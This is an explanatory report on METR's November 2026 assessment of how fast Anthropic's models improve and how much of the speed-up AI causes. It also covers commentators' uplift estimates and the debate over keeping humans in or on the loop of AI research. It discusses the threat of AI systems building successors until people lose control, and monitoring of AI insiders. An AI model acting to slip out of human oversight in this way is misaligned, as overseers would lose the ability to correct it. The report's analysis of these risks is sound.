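# Should people stay in the loop of AI research? Responses to METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic

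## What METR found at Anthropic and what "in the loop" means

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. AI R&D acceleration is the increase in the pace of AI progress that comes from using AI in AI research and development. The size of that increase matters for deciding how much of the research people should keep doing, or at least approving, themselves. Most of the evidence is inside the companies, and outsiders rarely see it.

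In the autumn of 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI itself had probably caused most of the speed-up. AP (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Within weeks, researchers, policy analysts and a lab employee had responded with proposals, some for preparing government and some for slowing AI development, though METR's measurement was narrower than the headline finding.

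### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that the team interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own, more specific list of what it received. The list includes measurements from pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) and reinforcement learning (a later phase, in which the developer rewards the model for solving tasks), as well as scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

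*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

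The largest limit was on publication, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before the assessment appeared. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details because they could help other developers move faster, and the decision drew criticism within days. Full publication might not have settled much, however, because METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to put it together.

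### A faster rate of improvement

The findings METR could publish centre on a number called AECI. Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers that someone can check. A single benchmark soon stops being useful, because once every new model scores close to the maximum, it can no longer show which is better. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on the automation of AI research, that models took only two years to go from low single digits to near the maximum on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmark scores into one number, the public Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from November 2025, scores about 154 on it. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of this index, and Anthropic can use it to score models the public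 has never used.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This doesn't mean that the models are 1.9 times as good. If the scores used to rise by ten points a year (a made-up figure), they would now rise by nineteen, which is roughly two years' progress at the old rate.

The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-fold estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the noise in the data under one way of doing the analysis. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that the estimate moved between 1.1 and 2.9 when METR varied the analysis. A figure of 1.1 is hardly an acceleration. The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that an earlier Anthropic document had put the speed-up at about 1.7, and that recent internal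 models raised it to 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and that its pace did not change lastingly.

The estimate drops further, to 1.4, when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would mean that Anthropic's earlier pace was faster than it looked, so 1.9 is too high. The second would be a reason to give 1.4 less weight, because other companies' scores would owe more to tuning.

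Drawing on more than AECI, METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define and check, and METR called the link to broader, messier work uncertain. It also warned that models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, that they may fit the tests too closely, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger.

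### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, had not contributed to the doubled pace. It thought that factors other than AI had probably helped in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026, perhaps about 80%. METR said it had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about it.

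That 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the old pace is 1, the new pace on AECI is 1.9, so the acceleration is 0.9. AI contributes 80% of that, or 0.72, and other causes contribute the remaining 0.18. The old pace plus AI's contribution is 1.72, or about 1.7 times the old pace. AI's share of all current progress would be 0.72 out of 1.9, or about 38%.

This is an illustration, not METR's own calculation. It assumes that the causes' effects add up, whereas a new training method may help partly because AI agents can tune it quickly. Multiplying the effects instead changes the result little (1.9 to the power of 0.8 is 1.67). *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also takes 1.7 as the speed-up due to AI that METR's figures imply. The uncertainty in the total matters much more than the choice of formula. With METR's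 outer values of 1.3 and 3 in place of 1.9, the same addition gives about 1.2 and 2.6.

The 1.7-fold figure is a measure of pace, not of how much more each researcher gets done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the help to researchers must be far larger, perhaps tenfold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that a pseudonymous writer has kept since 2024, offers a serious alternative to the guess about causes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and began using more reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist separated the index by company and saw that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's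 scores sped up only once, in late 2025, and by about as much. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough, so they may not explain Anthropic's either. Anthropic's could come from the same training technique, arriving a year or so later.

METR partly grants this, since it allows for other causes in late 2025. Its claim is about why progress is still fast a year later. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its August 2026 risk report, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes. The company was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had other causes, but believed its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". But OpenAI's steeper trend also held after 2024, with little help from agents, so a pace that stays high is weak evidence on its own that AI is the cause. METR has further reasons, but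 as Cotra observes, Anthropic redacted them. Outsiders can therefore use public scores to argue with METR about the size of the speed-up, but they mostly have to take its word on the cause.

### Recursive self-improvement

AI that speeds up its developers' work is still some way from replacing them. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors, each of which speeds up the next round. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." The company does not consider reaching that point inevitable, but thinks it could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for.

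People use the term loosely and often misunderstand each other as a result. In a July note on the economics of the subject, METR (2026) observed that some people apply it to any feedback from what models can do to how fast they improve, while others keep it for strong feedback. A company whose engineers use Claude to train the next Claude already meets the loose definition, but not Anthropic's. METR agreed with Anthropic on the facts, finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. However, researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

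*When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, either because more data and computing power turn out not to produce research judgment or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely and includes it for completeness. In the second, which Anthropic believes the evidence points to, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their successors, the amount of computing power determines how fast development goes, and people move to checking the output of a "virtual lab". In that future, Anthropic is least sure about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. The rare faults of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

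### In the loop and on the loop

The last two of those futures differ in the role people play. With a *human in the loop*, a process cannot continue until a person has decided or approved a step. With a *human on the loop*, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, if a change to a company's software waits until an engineer has read and accepted it, the engineer is in the loop. If an AI reviewer accepts the change while an engineer watches a dashboard, ready to reverse it, the engineer is on the loop. If the engineer falls asleep, the process stops in the first case but keeps running in the second.

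A person can be in the loop at some steps of AI research but not others, so the phrase means little unless the step is specified. The first step is choosing a question. Anthropic sees people's remaining advantage here, in deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

The next step is designing the experiments, and AI was already doing some of this by the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had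 chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

People have handed over writing code more completely than any other step. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People have also handed over running well-specified experiments. In a recurring test of how much the model can speed up a small training program, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

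It is less clear how far people remain in the loop when judging results and deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had gone wrong and followed a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the person's in 64% of cases. On 127 other moments, where the person's move was already strong, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time, so the results are far from showing that people have handed over judgment.

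The last steps are approving a large training run and the release of the finished model. These decisions are comparatively few and slow, so a person can make them without holding up much of the daily work. By then, though, the person is judging the combined result of thousands of earlier choices that perhaps nobody examined.

The faster the rest of the research goes, the more a person in the loop limits its overall speed. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. If human review takes a quarter of a project's time and AI makes the rest instantaneous, the project finishes four times as fast, and further improvement in the AI can't speed it up more. Anthropic has met a mild case of this, in which human code review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes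 before they merge. Anthropic calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. The speed-up itself therefore creates pressure to move people from in the loop to on the loop, and there is sometimes a respectable case for doing so.

### Anthropic's threshold and its November filings

Anthropic had written a rule for this situation before METR arrived. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets capability thresholds and specifies what the company must do on reaching them. Zinner describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is progress at twice the baseline pace.

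Anthropic compares the current pace of progress both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen under those conditions. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that the trend would bring still greater acceleration if it continued. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes such a doubling or only expects one.

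METR's estimate of 1.9 is almost exactly on this line, but its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed. The policy also uses a slightly different baseline period from METR's. Cotra read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed. METR had judged a crossing by mid-July plausible in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

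Anthropic's own position changed within two weeks, as it revised its prospectus for investors. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the United States requires a prospectus to list the risks. In the first version, of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though none of its current models exceeded it. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports another addition from the same day. Anthropic did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if that became technically possible.

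On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had written in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner sees no contradiction, since the first statement concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model. There is also a good reason to consider forecasts, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waited for them would always decide late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected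 or when.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical AI development activity and uses AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It also plans systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports that outsiders review. Most of this puts people on the loop, with AI doing much of the watching. Anthropic told investors in the same filing that it may lose sight of some processes in ways that people would find difficult to understand and control. On 2 November it had said it was considering changes to the policy to keep humans in control of frontier model development, but it gave no date for them.

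## How much of the research people still do

METR's headline figures measure how fast Anthropic's models improve, not how much of the research Anthropic's staff still do. The proposals that followed depend heavily on that share. If people do most of the work, keeping them in the loop slows a company only a little. If AI does nine tenths of it, waiting for a person at every step could take away much of the speed the company has gained.

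Commentators have therefore used the pace of progress to infer the speed of the research, and from that the speed of the researchers. Cotra published this calculation the day after METR's assessment appeared.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

A developer can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power or by finding a better method. A *compute multiplier* is a research advance that gives the same capability for less computing power, so a method that halves the compute a model needs has a multiplier of two. Cotra treats overall capability, or "effective compute", as a product:

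effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

AI that helps researchers can speed up the discovery of multipliers, but it doesn't bring Anthropic more chips. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speed-up must come from multipliers, so their discovery must speed up by a larger factor than overall progress does.

Suppose a company's training compute and multipliers both used to triple every year, so that its effective compute grew ninefold. At twice that pace, it makes two years' progress in one, so its effective compute grows 81-fold in a year. Training compute still only triples, so the multipliers must grow 27-fold. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so the company must find multipliers three times as fast. In general, if the overall pace rises *a*-fold, and *r* is the old growth rate of compute divided by that of the multipliers, the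 company must find multipliers *a* + (*a* − 1)*r* times as fast. In this example, *r* = 1. If the multipliers had grown ninefold a year while compute tripled, *r* would be one half, and the company would have to find multipliers 2.5 times as fast to double its pace.

Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to values of *r* between one half and one. Cotra then uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

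The next step goes from research to researchers. *Labor uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work unaided to match what they now do with AI. It has to be larger than the speed-up in research, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI help does not give them more of it. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to describe output that needs more than one input. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, it becomes:

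research speed = √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its previous trajectory, doubling the speed of research takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. This gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

Finally, Cotra allows for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and each new multiplier takes more work than the last. Hiring and growing compute made up for this at the old pace. At the new pace, Anthropic uses up easy ideas sooner, but its human workforce grows about as fast as before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold progress steady. Cotra suggests that after several months the uplift might need to be about 10. This figure is more a judgment than a calculation, and Cotra says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

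Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a "time warp bubble" in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, and thinks, reads and types ten times faster. This differs from having the output of a team of ten, because ten people have to coordinate and some of their work has to wait for other work. Anthropic probably could not have sped up this much no matter how many people it hired. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) makes the same inference and adds that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb. However, it says METR attributes "almost all" of the acceleration to AI, which is stronger than METR's guess of perhaps 80%.

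That difference matters because squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If AI's share of the pace, about 1.7, replaces 2 in the formula above, the speed multipliers are 2.05 to 2.4, and the labor uplift is about 4 to 6 before diminishing returns. With the outer values that METR said would not surprise it, the uplift is about 2 at the low end and 12 to 18 at the high end. So even someone who accepts every step of Cotra's reasoning can't tell from METR's published figures whether Anthropic's researchers work twice as fast or more than ten times as fast.

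The calculation also assumes that a point on AECI represents the same proportional gain in effective compute anywhere on the scale. If the newer models fit the benchmarks more closely, as METR warned they might, recent points required smaller gains in effective compute, and the research behind them sped up less than the calculation suggests.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Cotra has one independent-looking check. Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models give them an uplift of about 12, which is close to 10.

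There are good reasons not to rely on this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and concluded that the report's staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. That was an earlier survey, but people who estimate their own speed-up from memory face the same difficulty in any survey. Thomas Kwa (2026), in a July note on METR's website, recalls a trial in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Kwa attributes some of that error to inexperience with the tools, which is not a problem for Anthropic's staff. Lifland and colleagues, who otherwise treat METR's figures as cause for alarm, also acknowledge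 that self-reports may be too optimistic.

The trend in the staff reports is harder to dismiss than their level. The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 survey was a fourfold increase in output. If staff exaggerate by the same factor each time, a rise from 4 to 12 still means the true uplift tripled. But the March figure came from a survey and the later one from informal reports, so the two may not measure quite the same thing. METR also interviewed staff for its assessment, so its figures may already reflect some of the same impressions.

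### When faster work stops helping

Cotra's square rests on the assumption that enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of experiment compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ = 1. When σ is below 1, compute and labor are complements, so more of one helps little without more of the other.

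Small changes in the weights do little harm to Cotra's result. Kwa uses weights proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher now at METR, of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. These turn Cotra's range of 4 to 9 into about 3.5 to 7.4. A change in σ can break the calculation altogether. With equal weights, σ = 0.5 and experiment compute on its old path, the general formula becomes:

research speed = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/labor uplift)

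Even an infinite uplift would only double the speed of research, which is less than the 2.5-fold increase that Cotra's reasoning requires for the pace of progress to double. METR's finding could be evidence that compute is not such a strict bottleneck, or the bottleneck could be a reason to doubt that AI caused so much of the acceleration. The evidence that might decide between these interpretations is mostly unavailable. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

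A similar limit applies inside a researcher's own job, and it gives the most direct link between uplift and the work left to people. Let *p* be the share of the old working time that went to tasks AI can speed up, and *s* the factor by which it speeds them up. The rest of the work takes as long as before. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

By Amdahl's law, the part of a project that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI now does 80 hours' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80 hours shrank to nothing, the project would still take 20 hours, so it can never go more than five times as fast.

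| Share of old working time that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does it 10 times faster | If 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If Cotra's tenfold uplift is right, then by this formula the work that AI does not speed up took at most a tenth of researchers' time before they used AI. That would mean AI has sped up reading, planning and interpreting results as well as coding.

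But tasks that made up a tenth of the old work can now take much more than a tenth of a researcher's day. In the 100-hour project, the 20 hours that AI could not speed up were a fifth of the work, and they are now about 71% of the time. A researcher could truthfully report both that AI does most of the work and that most of the day goes to work that AI can't speed up. Lifland and colleagues mention a graph in which Anthropic shows the percentage of its research and development tasks at each level of automation. Because it shows shares of tasks, such a graph can't by itself show how much human time remains or how much the remaining tasks delay the rest.

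The same arithmetic applies to the time spent keeping a person in the loop. Suppose human approval used to take 2 hours of a 100-hour project. Dropping it would have saved 2% of the time. If the project now takes 10 hours and approval still takes 2 of them, dropping it would save 20% and make the project 1.25 times as fast. Approval's share of the project time has grown tenfold, even though the company has not added any oversight.

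### Kwa's estimate from code output

Kwa's July note instead estimates labor uplift from the amount of code merged, which Anthropic can count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa asks how much more research that represents. He stresses that the modelling and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

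If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code had to stay in fixed proportion to the rest of their work, code output could at most double. Even if coding took no time at all, they would have only twice as much time for everything else. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either researchers now write code for things they would once have settled by thought or not attempted, or much of the new code has very little value.

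Kwa mostly takes the first reading. If *M* is the increase in code output and β (beta) is the share of time that used to go to coding, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a labor uplift of *M* to the power β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

The estimate barely depends on σ, which here describes how well code substitutes for other work. Kwa gets between 2.75 and 2.91 for values of σ from 0.5 to 2. When σ is 0.5, AI must speed up coding about 23-fold to explain the eightfold increase in code, and coding shrinks to 17% of the working day. When σ is 2, AI speeds up coding only about fivefold, but researchers spend 83% of their time on it. These two differences nearly cancel, partly because the increase happens to be eightfold, and would not do so for much larger increases.

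The estimate is more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at one half after asking colleagues what seemed reasonable. A β of 0.3 gives an uplift of about 1.9, and a β of 0.7 gives 4.3. If AI helps less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also writes longer code for the same function. If the code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to around 2. People also write some code only because it now takes little effort, or because it is fun. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistics for one sanity check. Taking all this into account, his central estimate is about 2.5.

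That is far from Cotra's 10, partly because Kwa's figures come from the spring and METR's assessment describes October. Kwa also counts only coding agents. In his formula, eight times the code gives a tenfold uplift only if AI also speeds up everything other than coding by about 12.5 times. Even with twenty times the code, the other work would have to go five times faster. So Cotra's estimate can be right only if AI has become very useful outside coding, and code counts can't show whether it has.

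Cotra's steps can also be run in reverse from Kwa's 2.5. The square root is about 1.6, so research would go 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. This is below the 1.7 that METR's central figures imply for AI's contribution, but not absurdly far below, given how wide METR's range is. Kwa guessed that the pace would double at an uplift of about 3.5. His figure is lower than Cotra's steps would give because he applied Greenblatt's weights to research and development as a whole, without separate steps for training compute and diminishing returns.

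As Kwa points out, better data on how researchers divide their time would narrow the range by showing whether they have moved towards coding or away from it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers how the company's researchers divide their time, as well as lines of code changed and experiments run.

### Salvaggio's objection to "self"

All of these calculations concern people who work faster with AI, but recursive self-improvement requires more than that. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Eryk Salvaggio objects to treating METR's figures as signs of it and asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. A model does not improve by itself, because something has to generate a signal that tells a better version from a worse one, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. Salvaggio quotes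 a technical paper's claim that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment."

Coding and mathematics provide good training signals because a computer can check the results, for example by testing whether a program works. Developers use these signals in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that pass such checks. Salvaggio accepts that the method has produced real abilities, but objects to inferring from stronger performance on checkable tasks that models will gain the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Salvaggio argues that a loop of agents with the same training, if left to run without redirection, would behave like a microphone placed in front of its own speaker, converging on the same few tasks and ideas. As evidence, Salvaggio cites a study in which agents handled the engineering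 of research projects but failed to abandon approaches that were not working.

The point about benchmarks agrees with METR's report, which limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Epoch AI likewise noted that the acceleration it found in public models was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may be less general than it looks. The point about the "self" also helps correct loose talk, since people supplied the problem and the scoring rules even in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models.

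Still, the objection has little effect on Cotra's calculation, because a tenfold uplift does not require a closed loop or a "self". People could keep choosing every problem and every signal while AI did enough of the remaining work to double progress. Also, METR's guess was about the effect of AI in general, but Salvaggio reports it as being about AI assistance in code development.

Salvaggio's essay describes METR's report as "commissioned by Anthropic", shortly before the company's shares were due to begin trading. If this means that Anthropic paid for the report, it conflicts with METR's account of its funding. METR states that it is funded by donations, that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models, and that it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)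 says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. An unpaid request would be consistent with these statements, but readers are likely to take "commissioned" to mean that Anthropic paid.

The essay more fairly describes METR elsewhere as an independent organisation with close ties to the industry. METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could redact the report. These are better reasons for caution than a payment METR says it does not accept.

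### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

Even a very large uplift would not have to lead to runaway progress. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued this on 27 September, more than five weeks before METR's report. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) grants that AI already helps to improve itself. But he concludes from the best current data that even if self-improvement were fully autonomous, the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

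A simplified version of Naam's argument shows how AI can contribute to its own development through a loop too weak to sustain itself. Suppose an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement one fifth as large, which produces another one fifth as large as that. The gains add up to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25, so the loop adds a quarter to the original improvement and then dies out. For the gains to keep going without outside help, each would have to produce another at least as large.

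Naam thinks the loop is weak because ideas get harder to find and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Researchers may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing down. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that impressive AI figures hide sharply diminishing returns.

Naam and Cotra both start from diminishing returns but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Cotra takes the doubled pace of progress as given and infers that if ideas are getting harder to find, AI must be helping even more than it seems. Naam expects that, for the same reason, the effect of AI's help will fade in the future unless that help keeps growing. They could both be right. AI might speed up researchers tenfold and progress twofold, and progress might then settle at the new pace.

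Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay on his blog, replied to it in his introduction. He finds the case cogent but remains agnostic because he thinks it rests on many assumptions, so people will have to wait and see. He also doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he thinks AI is already superhuman in many respects and will look "godlike" by 2040 with or without an explosion.

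METR's report is the more serious challenge, though METR did not write it as an answer to Naam. Naam wrote in one of his essay's headings that there are no signs of acceleration. METR estimates that by then Anthropic had been improving its models at about twice the old pace for most of a year, partly through models the public could not see. This weakens that part of Naam's case. It does less damage to his claim about runaway growth, since a pace that doubled once and then held would be consistent with a weak loop, though one that kept rising would not. Lifland and colleagues ran their forecasting model on the assumption that AI's contribution had risen from 1.2 times the old pace in May to 1.7 times in November. If that is correct, the pace was still rising, but half a year is a short period to judge from.

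In September, Naam conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be the next to do so, and that better data were needed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published after METR's report, uses data from inside two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and Google. It compares the length of tasks AI can complete in real work there with the length benchmark trends would predict. Task length is the time a person would need. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Predictions from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, were more than 110 times too long for both. Naam adds that the real figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends implied.

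If AI reliably completes only fairly short pieces of real research, people still have to divide the work and combine the results. In the bottleneck formula, *p* would then be well below what a tenfold uplift requires. But neither company is Anthropic, and a researcher who hands over many short tasks may still save a lot of time.

### Capabilities that are harder to measure

METR soon published more evidence, this time on models that the public can use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state their conclusion in the title of their 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

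METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Recently this length has doubled about every four months. The measure gets harder to maintain as models improve, because someone has to do a task before METR can know how long it takes a person, and paying skilled people to spend weeks or months on one task is expensive. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

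The report also adds more open-ended tasks, where success is harder to define. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some AI capabilities still continued to improve exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

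These results count against the idea that AI has taken over all of research, at least with public models. They don't show how much of the research people still do at Anthropic, which has stronger models in-house and may get useful help from a model that could not design a good test alone. METR also can't repeat this evaluation as easily as a coding benchmark. A computer can score thousands of programs overnight, but METR's researchers had to read the proposed tests and decide whether any was worth running.

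## RAND's case for preparing government now

METR can measure how fast Anthropic is moving, but it has no authority over the company. A government can pass laws that bind a lab, and it also has to deal with the results of faster research. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND who studies technology together with the people and institutions that use it, says now is the time to prepare. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s.

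Steratore was speaking on the radio programme Marketplace Tech on 24 November 2026. Marketplace introduced the interview, in *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), with METR's estimates of the doubled pace and AI's 80% share, then turned to insiders' warnings about recursive self-improvement and "a rapid explosion in capabilities". METR's estimates describe a faster pace at a company where people still direct the research, so they fall well short of showing an explosion. Marketplace also asked whether government can keep up, and recommended RAND's paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* for further reading.

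Governments have reason to start early even without an explosion, because they take so long to build anything new. Suppose it takes eighteen months to win a budget, hire specialists and get a new office working. At twice the old pace, models would improve as much in that time as they once did in three years. With the lowest and highest values that METR said would not surprise it, the figure would be about two years or four and a half years. An office designed around today's models could open with tests that no longer suit the latest ones.

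The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever someone evaluates a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, points out in its *Technical primer* (2026) that research could move faster than the work of measuring what models can do, assessing the risks, and developing and testing safeguards. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. If Anthropic's research had been moving twice as fast as before, the company would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five months.

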